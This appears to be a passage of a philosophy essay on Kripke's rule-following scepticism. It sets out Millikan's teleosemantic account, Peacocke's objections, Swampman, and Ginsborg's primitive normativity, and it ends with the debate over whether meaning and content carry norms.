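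The male hoverfly follows the proximal rule in order to follow another, "If you see a female, catch it." Millikan calls this second rule distal because it concerns things beyond the fly's body. Pebbles and distant birds also trigger the chase, and when he chases a bird he may turn exactly as the proximal rule requires, yet the turn fails in its purpose of catching a female.

Millikan proposes that human thought works similarly. People have proximal rules for responding to experiences and to other thoughts, and following these rules produces true thoughts more or less reliably, so someone who reasons well from good evidence may still reach a false conclusion. Different people may also use different proximal rules to reach the same truths, as a surveyor and an aerial photographer can make the same map. Millikan asks whether Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, used the same proximal rules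 for English as other speakers and, if not, whether she therefore spoke a different language.

In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan describes theoretical inference as the growth of a thinker's internal model of the world, on principles that themselves model logical and causal dependencies. The step from "p and q" to "q" would then be correct because "and" maps onto the world so that the step never adds anything false to an accurate model. Millikan can therefore agree with Peacocke that the step preserves truth, but she disagrees about why "and" has its meaning. Her explanation does not require the thinker to find anything compelling, or most people to reason well. She writes that rationality could be a biological norm for human beings although they often fall short of it.

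### How something newly learnt can have a function

Millikan needs to explain how a rule that someone learns at school can have a biological function, since natural selection has not favoured anyone for answering 125 to 68 + 57. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the hoverfly argument to "plus" by suggesting that following the quus rule does not explain why our predecessors survived. That is true, but for most of them, doing written sums does not explain it either.

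A rat that falls ill after eating something will refuse anything that tastes the same. It inherits a mechanism for following the rule "If illness follows eating a substance, do not eat anything with that taste again." If the rat eats soap and falls ill, the rule entails that it should avoid the taste of soap. Doing so thereby becomes one of its biological purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The purpose remains even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness.

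Millikan gives another example in her reply to Peacocke. One of two identical twins plays the violin and has callouses on the fingertips of the left hand. The other plays the clarinet and has a callous on the right thumb. The callouses have different functions, since one set protects fingertips and the other a thumb. But they also share the function of preventing damage to whatever tissue lies beneath them. This shared function is relational, because it specifies what a callous protects by its relation to the callous. It has stayed the same for generations, while the particular functions vary with what each person does. Millikan thinks learnt concepts work the same way, though through more stages. Inherited mechanisms for forming concepts have kept the same relational function, and a child's experience determines what a particular concept is for.

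So what a speaker means by "plus" depends on how general human rules for forming concepts apply to her training in arithmetic. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover these rules. When asked how she knows that we don't all mean quus, she answers that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and we would say so with the words "we all mean plus." This answers a doubt about whether speakers can state what they mean, but it doesn't show that the rules for forming concepts yield addition. To show that, Millikan would have to apply the hoverfly argument to learning. Presumably the mechanisms for forming concepts helped earlier learners by picking up the general pattern behind a few examples, and that pattern doesn't include the clause that turns addition into quaddition. This is plausible, but the argument is incomplete until psychologists describe the mechanisms.

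Some critics doubt that the approach extends to every concept. Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, argues that it leaves concepts such as *electron* indeterminate. *Electron* might refer directly to a kind of particle, or to whatever fits a certain description. Burnston thinks Millikan can't choose between these without appealing to further mental contents, which her naturalism rules out.

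### The problem of reduced content

Peacocke objects that a teleological theory assigns beliefs too little content. Suppose that someone believes that all stars contain hydrogen. Her belief has a consequence for each star, namely that it contains hydrogen. Some stars are so far away that nothing about them can ever affect her. Peacocke's objection can then be set out as follows:

1. According to the teleological theorist, the content of a belief is the condition that explains how the belief helps the thinker when everything is working properly.
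2. Facts that never affect her make no difference to whether the belief helps her.
3. The belief would therefore help her just as much if only those consequences that affect her were true.
4. So, by the theorist's own standard, the content of her belief should be this weaker condition, and the belief should count as true even if a star beyond her reach contains no hydrogen.

But she believes something about all stars. The weaker condition is its reduced content.

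Beliefs about the past raise the same problem. Someone may believe that it rained on a certain hillside one morning a thousand years ago. If every effect of the rain has disappeared, no consequence of her belief affects her, and its reduced content would not require the weather that day to have been any particular way.

The objection is awkward for Millikan because it resembles her own argument against the quoverfly rule. She dismissed that rule's clause about resting by arguing that the explanation works without it, and Peacocke can argue the same about the distant stars.

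### Millikan's reply

Millikan replies that Peacocke looks for an explanation in the wrong place, in how one particular belief happens to help one thinker. The theorist instead needs a single mapping rule that covers most past successes and that the mechanisms producing and using beliefs can both work with. She asks how belief-producing mechanisms could vary a thinker's beliefs according to which consequences would one day affect that thinker, and what use such beliefs would be.

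Millikan points out that most beliefs about the past are about things like where someone put the glue yesterday or whether they remembered to pay the telephone bill, rather than ancient history. These beliefs have often helped people because things had happened as they believed. The same mapping rule applies to the belief about the hillside, although that belief may never be useful, just as a bee dance can be about nectar that no bee will ever reach.

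Millikan's examples of universal beliefs are just as ordinary. Someone believes that all the cookies she made have been eaten, or that all the students turned up for the exam. Every cookie and every student matters here, so the truth of the whole belief explains its usefulness. Millikan also imagines betting Peacocke a million pounds that at least one Londoner over seven feet tall will answer an advertisement. The advertisement offers Peacocke's million to the first who does. If Peacocke wins, it is probably because his belief that all Londoners are under seven feet tall is true. He could also win because all the very tall Londoners were in jail, but universal beliefs do not normally help people in that way.

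The reply works well for beliefs about the past. Peacocke could try to generalize the weaker content by saying that a belief about the past is true if and only if its consequences that affect the thinker are true. This rule would also fit the belief about the glue. But Millikan can treat an effect on the thinker as she treats oxygen for the bees. The belief could not have helped without the effect, but the thinker's mechanisms do not systematically vary her beliefs according to which facts will affect her, so the effect is not part of what the beliefs map.

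Millikan's account is less certain when she moves from cookies to stars. A rule on which "all" covers every item gives the same result for the cookies as a rule on which it covers only items within the thinker's causal reach. The mechanisms that produce beliefs can't check distant stars, so their abilities don't favour the unrestricted rule. Millikan could say that the restriction is a needless complication, like the one in the quoverfly rule, and that "all" makes the same contribution to every belief. That is a reasonable answer, but it relies again on the distinction between natural and artificial generalisations, and also on her simplifying assumption that people have special inherited mechanisms for universal beliefs.

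Mathematical beliefs are harder still for Millikan to explain. None of the examples in her reply is mathematical, and no past success can have depended on every case of a claim about all numbers. Numbers do not affect anyone, and the mechanisms that produce beliefs cannot make a belief vary with whether 7 + 5 is 12, because it could not have been anything else. She might begin with practical uses of arithmetic, such as combining two herds and counting the animals, where larger herds give larger totals. Successes of this kind could establish a mapping rule for "plus" that extends to numbers nobody has used. To reach beliefs about all numbers, she would have to combine that rule with the unrestricted rule for "all". Peacocke's determination theory avoids this difficulty because it assigns a concept the semantic value that makes certain steps correct, whether or not the relevant facts ever affect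 the thinker.

### Swampman and functions from learning

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would talk and behave as Davidson did but have no evolutionary or personal history. Artiga (2012) observes that any theory on which a representation needs a causal history must deny that Swampman represents anything, and calls this an unwelcome result. The same problem arises for inference. If Swampman passes from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet", Millikan has to say there is no norm for him to satisfy, whereas Peacocke can say that Swampman has the concept of conjunction and has reasoned correctly.

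Defenders can answer that they are offering a theory of what content is, as a chemist offers a theory of what water is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people can recognise water without being experts on its nature, and the same may be true of thoughts. An intuition about a creature nobody will ever meet would then be weak evidence against the theory. This answer seems fair for what Swampman's word "water" refers to. It is less convincing for conjunction, because the past seems irrelevant to whether his conclusion follows.

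Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, takes a middle position, on which Swampman's states gain content once there is a suitable causal reason why the structures behind them persist. Accounts that base functions on learning, such as Fred Dretske's appeal to conditioning, can also shorten the history that a thinker needs. Suppose a state of a rat's brain indicates that a tone is sounding, and the rat gets food if it presses a lever during the tone. Training connects the state to lever-pressing because the state indicates the tone, and this gives the state the function of indicating the tone. If a buzzer later sets off the same state, the rat has misrepresented the buzzer as the tone. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), likewise counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, alongside natural selection. Millikan's rat acquires its purpose of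 avoiding soap from an evolved mechanism, whereas on Dretske's view learning itself selects what a state is for. Swampman could then acquire functions by learning, though he would have none when he first appeared.

Learning makes the choice between addition and quaddition more pressing. If a pupil has only practised with numbers below 57, her teacher has rewarded both functions equally, and the theorist again has to argue that quaddition's extra clause plays no role. Feedback can also be wrong. If her teacher has always accepted 28 as the answer to 19 + 19, an account based only on reinforcement has trouble explaining why she has learnt addition badly rather than some other function well. The same difficulty arises for functions that a model acquires in training.

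### History without causal power

Millikan accepts that having a certain history is not a causal power. A heart pumps because of its muscle and nerves, not because it has the function of pumping. It has that function because earlier hearts pumped. Since the content of a belief also depends on its history, she concludes that reasons, as such, are not causes.

She still thinks that reasons explain what people do. We can explain why a washing machine's door is locked by saying that the machine has not finished spinning and that the door is designed to stay locked until it has. This explanation places the event in the machine's normal operation and points to a physical mechanism without describing it. On her view, explanations that cite a person's beliefs and desires are of the same kind.

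On this account, the speaker who answers 125 need not be aware of the history that makes her answer correct, and that history guides her only through the brain and training it has left her with. Kripke also required that whatever makes her answer correct justify her in giving it, and it is hard to see how such a history could. Millikan suspects that Kripke was troubled most by the fact that nothing before the speaker's mind determines which rule she is following, and says that she offers no solution to that problem.

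## Ginsborg's account of primitive normativity

In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, Ginsborg (2011) begins with how the answer 125 strikes the speaker, which Millikan's account of what makes the answer correct can leave out. Ginsborg argues that people can take a response to be appropriate to what came before without recognising any rule that it follows. She calls this kind of appropriateness primitive normativity and uses it to explain what it is to follow a rule or to mean something by a word.

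### The child who says 42

A child who can recite the numerals into the hundreds has just learnt to count by twos. When she gets to 40, she goes on to 42 without hesitating. An adult stops her and asks why she said 42, and whether she shouldn't have said 43 instead.

Her answer will depend on how she learnt. If her teacher had her add two to 2, then to 4, then to 6, she can justify her answer by a rule, replying that she is adding two and that 40 and two make 42. But Ginsborg also imagines a child who learnt to count by twos by hearing other people recite "2, 4, 6, 8" and following their example. This child may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" and may have no idea what saying 42 after 40 has in common with saying 40 after 38. Even so, she would be surprised and puzzled if someone suggested 43, and would insist that 42 comes next, or belongs after 40, or fits what she was saying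 before.

If we take her at her word, she is claiming that she ought to say 42. The claim depends on the context, because 42 would not have fitted a different series, but not on her recognising a rule. Similarly, a child who does not yet have the concept green may sort objects by colour and feel that a green spoon belongs in the box of green things and a blue one does not. Another child, who has laid out rods of two, four, six and eight units, may be confident that the ten-unit rod comes next without having grasped that each rod is two units longer than the last.

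Ginsborg takes the idea of primitive normativity from Immanuel Kant's account of beauty. According to Kant, someone who finds a thing beautiful thinks everyone ought to respond as she does, although she has no concept or criterion from which this follows.

### The child and the parrot

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "green" when it sees something green. The training explains why the parrot says "green" rather than "grün", but doesn't fully explain which objects it will say the word in response to. Even if everything in the training sample was green, opaque and inedible, a typical parrot will go on to say "green" when it sees a translucent green cup or a green apple. Ginsborg attributes this to an innate second-order disposition, a tendency to acquire one disposition rather than another from the same training.

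Ginsborg thinks the child's behaviour has the same sort of explanation. The child says 42 because human beings naturally go on in this way after such training. Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, has a different natural tendency. Unlike the parrot, the child takes her response to be appropriate.

The child says 42 because of her natural dispositions, not because of this attitude, and an animal with no sense of appropriateness could have dispositions of the same kind. According to Ginsborg, 42 strikes the child as appropriate because she is disposed to say it. Ginsborg still thinks that the attitude makes a difference, though she describes it with a metaphor, saying that the child doesn't respond "blindly".

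Ginsborg's better argument for the importance of primitive normativity concerns learning. She concedes that she can't definitively rule out that the child only has certain feelings, such as pleasure at the prospect of an adult's approval, or that the child has already grasped the rule "add two" and just can't put it into words. But if a child needed the concept green to sort green things, she could not acquire the concept by learning to sort them. And if sorting were only an ability to discriminate, like a parrot's, it is hard to see how getting better at it would help her grasp what green things have in common. A child who sees the green things as belonging together has made some progress towards the concept.

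Psychologists might find that a mechanism in the child's brain represents the rule "add two". Ginsborg can accept this, because the child herself has no access to that representation and so can't be relying on it when she takes 42 to fit.

### The reply to Kripke in two steps

Kripke assumes that the speaker can't justify her confidence in the answer 125 without first establishing that she meant addition, because she is confident about 125 only if she is confident that it accords with what she meant.

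Ginsborg rejects this assumption. The speaker and the sceptic agree that the speaker answered 5 to "2 plus 3" and 12 to "7 plus 5". Ginsborg says that, given those answers, the speaker ought to say 125, whatever she meant by "plus" and even if she meant nothing by it. 125 fits her earlier answers as 42 fits the child's series. Ginsborg (2020) points out in *Going on as one ought* that Kripke himself asks whether 125 conforms to something in the speaker's past, not just whether it is the correct sum. But he sometimes describes this as conforming to her past usage and sometimes as conforming to what she meant.

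Ginsborg appeals to intuition to explain what entitles anyone to say that 42 or 125 is appropriate. If a child has counted by twos up to 40 and wants to know what comes next, we tell her 42 without first establishing which rule she was following. An abnormal child might feel just as strongly that 43 comes next. Ginsborg denies that the two children's claims are on a par, and says our intuition in favour of 42 outweighs any theoretical argument that they are.

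Ginsborg holds to this even in a harder case. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a child says 30, 32, 126, 128, and insists that this is the right way to go on. She is listing the neighbours of the Mersenne primes, which are primes one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 31 and 127. Although the child is obviously gifted, on Ginsborg's view she owes us an explanation of why 30 fits, while a child who says 10 owes none.

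Kripke argues that because many rules fit 2, 4, 6, 8, there is no unique appropriate next number. This follows only if a response must conform to a rule to be appropriate, and Ginsborg is right that Kripke doesn't defend that assumption. But on her own account, what strikes people as appropriate depends on how they are disposed to go on. A child who says 43 instead of 42 has an intuition with the same kind of origin as ours. So in her first step, Ginsborg asserts that 42 is the appropriate response without giving this child any reason to agree.

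In the second step, Ginsborg claims that meaning addition by "plus" consists in being reliably disposed to answer "plus" questions with the sum and, in answering, taking each response to be primitively appropriate in light of one's earlier uses. The first condition is the dispositional account that Kripke criticised, and the second is supposed to answer his objection that dispositions concern what a speaker will do, not what she should do. Salt that fails to dissolve hasn't made a mistake, but a speaker who forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57 has failed to give the answer that she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg thinks this is enough for her answer to count as a mistake. It doesn't imply that she had a reason to answer correctly, a claim that many opponents of the normativity of meaning attack.

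Someone can take a response to be appropriate without taking other responses to be mistaken. A child who says 42 may think that another child who says 43 is uttering a word at random. If taking a response to be appropriate required taking others to be mistaken, Ginsborg's account would be circular, because she explains mistakes in terms of meaning and meaning in terms of appropriateness.

The appropriate answer can also differ from the correct one. Suppose a speaker, without realising it, now means quaddition by "plus". She is disposed to answer 5 to 68 + 57 and to regard 5 as appropriate. According to Ginsborg, 5 is the correct answer given what she means, but 125 is still the appropriate one given her past uses. What she means therefore depends on what she takes to be appropriate, even when she is wrong.

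### Whether the sceptic can ask about "appropriate"

The sceptic will want to treat "appropriate" as he treated "plus", by suggesting that the child used to mean quappropriate, which has agreed with appropriate so far but now requires 43. An account based on similarity faces this kind of challenge. If the child says 42 is right because she is doing the same as before, she relies on a rule, "do the same", and the sceptic can ask whether by "same" she meant "quame", where doing the quame after 40 means saying 43.

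Ginsborg replies that the child never gave herself a rule to go on appropriately. The child does not conclude that 42 is appropriate by consulting what she once meant by "appropriate", so it doesn't matter what she meant.

This answers a question about the child's past, but the sceptic can also ask about the present. To take 42 to be appropriate, she must have a thought with content, and the sceptic's argument is supposed to apply to thoughts as well as words. Adrian Haddock has questioned whether Ginsborg's account avoids the sceptic's regress, and it seems most likely to return here. If something further has to give the child's attitude its content, the sceptic can ask what gives that further thing its content.

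Ginsborg concedes that her account presupposes a capacity to think of a response as fitting. She treats this as a special case, because grasping the concept of fittingness doesn't seem to depend on learning to go on from past uses of a word. Her account is therefore only partly reductive, because it explains meaning in terms of something more basic but leaves one attitude unexplained.

This concession is less damaging than it looks. Kripke found a primitive state of meaning addition mysterious largely because it would be a state of a finite mind that settles infinitely many cases. The child's attitude concerns only her current response, and Ginsborg relies on the speaker's dispositions to cover the other cases. But Ginsborg hasn't shown what makes this attitude a thought about appropriateness rather than something else, and she would have to say that nothing more basic does.

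### Which past uses a response has to fit

In *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, Miller raises three problems for the first step. First, speakers have forgotten most of their past uses of "plus", which for Ginsborg include the uses they have observed in parents and teachers. Miller says it seems far-fetched that they know how to conform to a history they can't describe. Second, no two speakers are likely to have the same history, so it is puzzling that both ought to answer 125. Third, real histories contain mistakes. A child may have recited 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16 on the way to 40. Miller doubts that 42 fits this series, even if it fits the perfect one, and if we discount 15 as a mistake, we seem to be judging the series by the rule "add two".

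The difference between histories is the easiest to deal with, because different series can have the same continuation. A child who started from 20 and one who started from 2 should both say 42 after 40. Ginsborg could also say that 15 fails to fit the numbers around it in the same primitive sense in which 42 fits. A child could notice this without knowing the rule. It would be harder to say this about a history with so many errors that no pattern stands out.

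Forgetting is more of a difficulty. A forgotten history can still affect what seems to fit. For example, a speaker may feel that a new plural sounds right without being able to list the words she learnt as a child. But Ginsborg needs the speaker to take 125 to be appropriate in light of her past uses. If the speaker has no beliefs about those uses, it isn't obvious how her attitude is about them rather than just caused by them.

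### Attitude before truth

Peacocke's and Ginsborg's accounts both rest on something that a thinker accepts without deriving it from anything else. For Peacocke, this is a transition that the thinker finds compelling because of its form, which any number of other transitions share. For Ginsborg, it is a particular response that seems to the thinker to fit a particular context. Her examples are about numerals and colours, but she could presumably say something similar about "and". A child who hears "it is cold and wet" and says "it is wet" would take her answer to fit both what she has just heard and how she and others have used "and" before.

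They also disagree about whether truth comes before the thinker's attitude. Peacocke thinks a step is correct because it preserves truth. Ginsborg (2012), in *Meaning, Understanding and Normativity*, thinks a more basic kind of correctness must be in place before anything can be true or false. She adapts an example from Wittgenstein in which a builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. In her version, the assistant also lifts a tarpaulin and says "Slab" when he finds a slab underneath.

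Automata could do all this, and so could a man under hypnosis. Their utterances would indicate slabs, as smoke indicates fire, but they wouldn't mean anything by "slab", because they wouldn't understand it. Ginsborg argues that to understand the word, the assistant must regard his uses of it as correct. Regarding them as correct can't just mean regarding them as true, since only an utterance that already has a meaning can be true.

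Ginsborg openly says that the attitude is normative and that she can't reduce it to anything else, so Ludwig's suspicion that Peacocke includes a norm without saying so doesn't apply to her. But she has no equivalent of Peacocke's truth function for "and", which settles whether further steps are correct, whatever the thinker is disposed to say about them. On her account, only the speaker's disposition to give the sum picks out addition, so this disposition has to extend to every pair of numbers.

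### Finitude, error and the right function

Kripke objected that a speaker has no disposition to give the sum of numbers too large for her to grasp. Ginsborg (2011) assumes that this objection and the objection from error can be answered, and she defends the assumption in another paper. The defence she describes relies on ideal conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even though it won't dissolve in a saturated solution, and a speaker may likewise be disposed to give the sum even though she can't grasp the numbers.

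In *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity*, Miller (2019) finds Ginsborg's response to the finitude objection inadequate, and *Rule-following and finitude* also treats the objection to dispositional accounts as convincingly established. The comparison with salt fails for the same reason as Blackburn's comparison with glass, because the speaker, unlike salt or glass, would have to become a different kind of thing. The normative attitude doesn't help either, since a speaker who can't take in a question can't regard any answer to it as appropriate.

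The attitude explains error less well than Ginsborg suggests. A speaker who forgets to carry will usually think at the time that 115 is the right answer. If 115 is a mistake, it must be because she is disposed to regard 125 as appropriate when nothing interferes. That seems right for a single slip, which she would correct on checking. But if she always answers 28 to 19 + 19 and always regards 28 as appropriate, Ginsborg's account seems to imply that 28 is correct given what she means.

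Ginsborg could avoid both problems by saying that what a speaker means depends on which responses are appropriate, regardless of which ones the speaker thinks are appropriate. Given the speaker's other answers, 28 doesn't fit, and past uses of "plus" could make exactly one answer appropriate for each question, including questions too long for anyone to read. But Ginsborg would have to give up her claim about the speaker who unknowingly means quaddition, since that speaker would now mean addition and get 68 + 57 wrong. Ginsborg would also need a norm that settles infinitely many cases with nothing more basic to explain how, which is much like the primitive state that Kripke called mysterious.

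Verheggen objects that Ginsborg doesn't explain what makes it possible for an expression to have correctness conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point. The sceptic showed that a pattern of responses fits more than one function, and the same seems true of a pattern of responses that a speaker *ought* to give. The entry also raises this problem for Robert Brandom, who explains meaning by the commitments and entitlements that speakers attribute to one another. Ginsborg regards her norms as natural and not socially instituted, but this doesn't help her choose between functions.

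Ginsborg's best answer is that an expression has correctness conditions because the speaker is disposed to regard certain responses as appropriate and can fail to give them. This explains how mistakes are possible. But it explains why they are departures from addition, and not from some similar function, only by appealing again to the speaker's dispositions.

Miller concludes that the account threatens to collapse either into a purely dispositional one or into full anti-reductionism, which holds that nothing more basic explains facts about meaning. He also sees no motive for preferring it to anti-reductionist views such as Barry Stroud's and John McDowell's, but Ginsborg does have one. Anti-reductionists have trouble explaining why what people mean should be connected with what they actually say, so that someone who means addition, for example, will normally give the sum. Her account also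 helps explain how a child can come to grasp a new rule. These are good reasons to look for a position between dispositionalism and anti-reductionism, but they don't show that hers avoids collapsing into one of them.

### Understanding as a guide

Ginsborg rejects Kripke's requirement that whatever constitutes a speaker's meaning addition by "plus" should guide her answers. She argues that anything that guided a speaker's use of a word would already need to have a meaning, which would restart the regress of interpretations. She adds that the idea of guidance is the beginning of a philosophical theory of meaning, not part of our ordinary notion of it.

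Miller thinks Ginsborg is wrong to deny that a speaker's understanding guides her use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues elsewhere that a speaker can be guided by a rule without any further inference between accepting it and applying it, because she has been trained in a practice of following such rules. This would stop the regress. But Miller describes the practice in terms that already involve meaning, and he thinks philosophy can't explain it any further, whereas Ginsborg is looking for such an explanation.

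We naturally say that the speaker answered 125 *because* she understands "plus". Ginsborg can agree in one sense, since on her account understanding consists partly in a disposition to give the sum, and this disposition explains the answer. But a parrot's dispositions explain its responses in the same way. The sense of appropriateness that distinguishes the speaker from the parrot plays no part in explaining what she says, and this seems to be the point of Miller's objection.

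### Speakers who can state a rule

Ginsborg's account is most persuasive for children who can't say what they are doing. An adult who adds 6,847 and 5,968 on paper may have no sense that 12,815 fits anything. The adult accepts it because she worked through the columns, and she would have accepted another number if the procedure had produced it. The adult's confidence seems to depend on a rule, but primitive normativity was meant not to depend on one.

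Ginsborg replies that an adult who counts by twos can take 42 both to accord with the rule "add two" and simply to fit the series. She also thinks that people could not grasp rules without being able to take responses to be appropriate in the primitive sense. This is plausible for the smallest steps of a written sum. When the adult adds 7 and 8, she writes 5 and carries 1, and at some point she must do such things without consulting a further rule. But then her sense of what fits applies to these steps and not to the answer, so the account of what it is to mean addition would also have to mention the procedure.

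Ginsborg already allows one exception, for stipulated meanings. If she stipulates that "*" means quaddition, she may answer 5 to "68 * 57" because of that stipulation, without taking 5 to fit her earlier uses of the sign. She therefore limits her account to words that people can learn to use in the natural way that children learn a first language. "Plus" can be such a word, but at school many people also learn explicit methods for using it.

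## Whether meaning and concepts carry norms at all

Ginsborg and Kripke disagree about the norms of meaning, but both think there are some to explain. Åsa Wikforss, Kathrin Glüer and Anandi Hattiangadi, among others, doubt that there are any. Their doubt matters because, as Wikforss (2001) points out in *Semantic Normativity*, Kripke presents the claim that meaning is normative as a requirement on any theory of meaning. If he is right, a dispositional theory fails however well it picks out addition.

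The slogan "meaning is normative" can mean that uses of a word are correct or incorrect, that a speaker ought to use the word correctly, or that what she means by it guides her in using it. Sceptics about norms accept the first claim but deny that an obligation follows from it, or that meaning guides a speaker the way a rule of etiquette does.

### From "correct" to "ought"

In 1989, Boghossian argued from correctness to obligation. If "green" means green, the word applies correctly to green things and not to others, and he took this to imply "a whole set of normative truths" about a speaker's behaviour with the word. Glüer and Wikforss call this the simple argument in their 2009 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Normativity of Meaning and Content*.

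It is hard even to state the obligation. Suppose a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing if and only if it is green. There are far too many green things for anyone to label them all, and it seems that people can't be obliged to do what they can't. Suppose instead that she ought to apply the word *only if* the thing is green. Krister Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that this forbids nothing. If a tomato is red, it follows only that she is not obliged to call it green, and she might still be permitted to. Daniel Whiting therefore replaces "ought" with "may", so that she may call a thing green if and only if it is green. This requires nothing impossible and forbids her to call the tomato green.

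But the sceptics' main objection applies to Whiting's version too. They say that "correct", when applied to words, only sorts uses into two kinds, such as the true and the false. A botanist who sorts leaves into smooth and toothed does not imply that leaves ought to be smooth. *Belief, Correctness and Normativity* (Fassio 2011) quotes Allan Gibbard and Boghossian, who hold that correctness is itself normative. The sceptics answer that dictionaries list both normative and non-normative senses of "correct".

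Some normativists borrow a distinction from Gideon Rosen. We can say that a pianist played the notes of the Moonlight Sonata without invoking any norm. Calling her performance correct adds that it has the feature that makes performances of that kind correct. Likewise, they say, an application of "green" can be true, and also correct in a further, normative sense. Sceptics reply that the true applications of "green" are exactly the correct ones, so normativists need to show that a theory of meaning requires the normative notion as well. The theory doesn't seem to require it for inference, at least. A logician can establish, without saying what anyone ought to conclude, that the step from "p and q" to "q" never leads from truth to falsehood.

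### A speaker with good reason to lie

Suppose a violent man asks a woman what colour her neighbour's car is. The car is green, and she tells him that it is red. She has applied "red" incorrectly, since what she said is false. But it seems that she did what she ought to have done, and she made no mistake about the word, because her lie depends on "red" meaning red.

Whiting can say that the woman had an obligation to apply the word correctly but that a weightier one overrode it, as an emergency can override a promise to meet a friend for lunch. Hattiangadi tests this with the principle that mere desires can't override a genuine obligation. Not feeling like lunch, for example, doesn't release anyone from a promise to go. Suppose the woman tells a stranger on a train that the car is red, and neither of them cares whether it is true. Hattiangadi thinks the woman has no obligation here to apply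 "red" correctly, while Whiting insists that she has one and violates it, though not seriously.

Whiting seems to be in the weaker position. If we criticise the woman on the train, we criticise her for dishonesty, and we would do the same if she had deceived the stranger with a false map. Verheggen similarly argues that someone who misapplies a word on a whim does so precisely because of what she means by it, which leaves no *semantic* reason to criticise her. If there is a rule that one should assert only what one knows, it is a rule about assertion, not about the meaning of "red".

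The sceptics can explain why there often seems to be an obligation. *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* summarises Hattiangadi as holding that the only plausible "oughts" that follow from correctness depend on a speaker's desire to speak the truth or to communicate. Facts about the weather similarly imply that someone who wants to stay dry should take a coat, and nobody concludes that weather is normative. Verheggen sees a difference, because what a speaker means bears on what she should say whatever she is trying to do with her words. The woman who wants to mislead has to say "red" and not "green". This shows that meaning matters to every speaker's choice of words, but the "should" still comes from the speaker's aim.

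### Using a word properly without telling the truth

*Normativity and correctness*, a reply to Hattiangadi, distinguishes using a term correctly from applying it truthfully. A liar can use "red" correctly in this sense while applying it falsely. Someone who thinks "arcane" means ancient misuses the word if she calls an old and obscure ritual arcane, even though what she says is true. So perhaps the obligation is to use a word in accordance with its meaning, which a liar can do.

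A sceptic can reply that if a speaker regularly uses "arcane" where others use "ancient", then she means ancient by it and hasn't used it against its meaning. She may confuse people, but that gives her a reason to change only if she wants them to understand her. *Normativity and correctness* argues that the rules for using words bind speakers unconditionally, because following them is part of what it is to speak the language. But this seems to show that someone who doesn't follow the rules isn't speaking the language, not that she ought to speak it.

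Glüer and Wikforss go further. As Garcia Carpintero reports, they hold that an account of what constitutes meaning something already explains any impression that an "ought" is involved, and leaves no room for a genuine prescription. Their point fits Peacocke's account of conjunction well. If a person does not find the step from "p C q" to "p" compelling, where C is one of her concepts, then C is not the concept of conjunction, and she has broken no rule about conjunction.

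As a general principle, however, this looks too strong. The ban on spearing (jabbing an opponent with the stick) is partly constitutive of ice hockey, but players who spear someone and get penalized are still playing ice hockey, because the rule is in force whether or not they obey it. A normativist could say the same about rules for words, but would then have to explain what puts those rules in force. If a rule is in force only when speakers accept it, their acceptance is a state with content, and a philosopher who explains all content by rules will need a further rule to explain the content of that state.

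Guidance doesn't imply obligation either. The meaning of "red" guides the liar's choice of word, but only as any fact she knows might guide her. To show that meaning is normative, one would have to show that it guides speakers as a prescription does, and not just as a belief does.

### Boghossian's move to belief

In papers of 2003 and 2005, Boghossian gave up the view that linguistic meaning is normative. As Ginsborg recounts, he came to think that there is "nothing obviously normative about the notion of a truth condition", and that what a speaker should say depends on whether she wants to tell the truth. He thought that a person can decide to assert something she knows to be false, and it is still an assertion, but that she can't in the same way decide to believe it. Boghossian's norm for belief is that one ought to believe that p only if p is true.

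He then argued that the norm on belief carries over to content in general, because grasping the notion of content requires grasping the role contents play in belief. Contents also occur in desires, but he claimed that one can't have the concept of desire without the concept of belief. However, some evidence from developmental psychology suggests that children acquire the concept of desire first.

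In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Glüer and Wikforss argue that the attempt to add norms to content through belief fails. One of their objections is that a norm of truth cannot guide belief. Suppose someone tries to follow the rule of believing that it is raining only if it is raining. She must first find out whether it is raining, and by then she has already formed her belief. If that belief is false, the rule will still seem to her to support it. Boghossian can answer that people follow the norm of truth indirectly, by following rules such as believing what the evidence supports. This is a fair answer, but it means that the guidance comes from norms of evidence and inference.

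Even if there is a norm on belief, it may come from belief and not from content. Someone who imagines that a blue car is red thinks something false but does nothing wrong. The same is true of inference. In a proof, a person can suppose that it is cold and wet and correctly conclude that it is wet, without believing either. If she does believe that it is cold and wet, the correctness of the step still doesn't oblige her to believe that it is wet, because she may look outside, see dry pavements and give up her original belief instead.

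### Ginsborg's thin "ought"

These objections do not apply to the primitive normativity on which Ginsborg relies. She thinks Boghossian misread Kripke by equating the relevant correctness with truth. One of Wittgenstein's examples is a game in which one person claps whenever another does. A small child playing it may feel that she has to clap now, though a clap is neither true nor false. Ginsborg thinks the same sort of "ought" applies to continuing to use a word or extending a series.

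This "ought" gives the child no reason to act and does not require anything of her later. A child who has counted to 40 by twos can stop there, even though 42 would fit if she went on. So the liar is no problem for Ginsborg's view. The woman can recognise that "red" does not fit a green car the way it fitted the things she called red before, and still have no reason to say "green".

A sceptic might say that a norm this thin is just another way of sorting responses into those that fit and those that don't. Ginsborg would answer that what matters is the speaker's attitude to her response, and that a parrot has no such attitude. This seems a good defence of calling the attitude normative, but it doesn't support those who reject dispositional theories because they think meaning obliges speakers to do things.

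### Concepts and reasons for judgement

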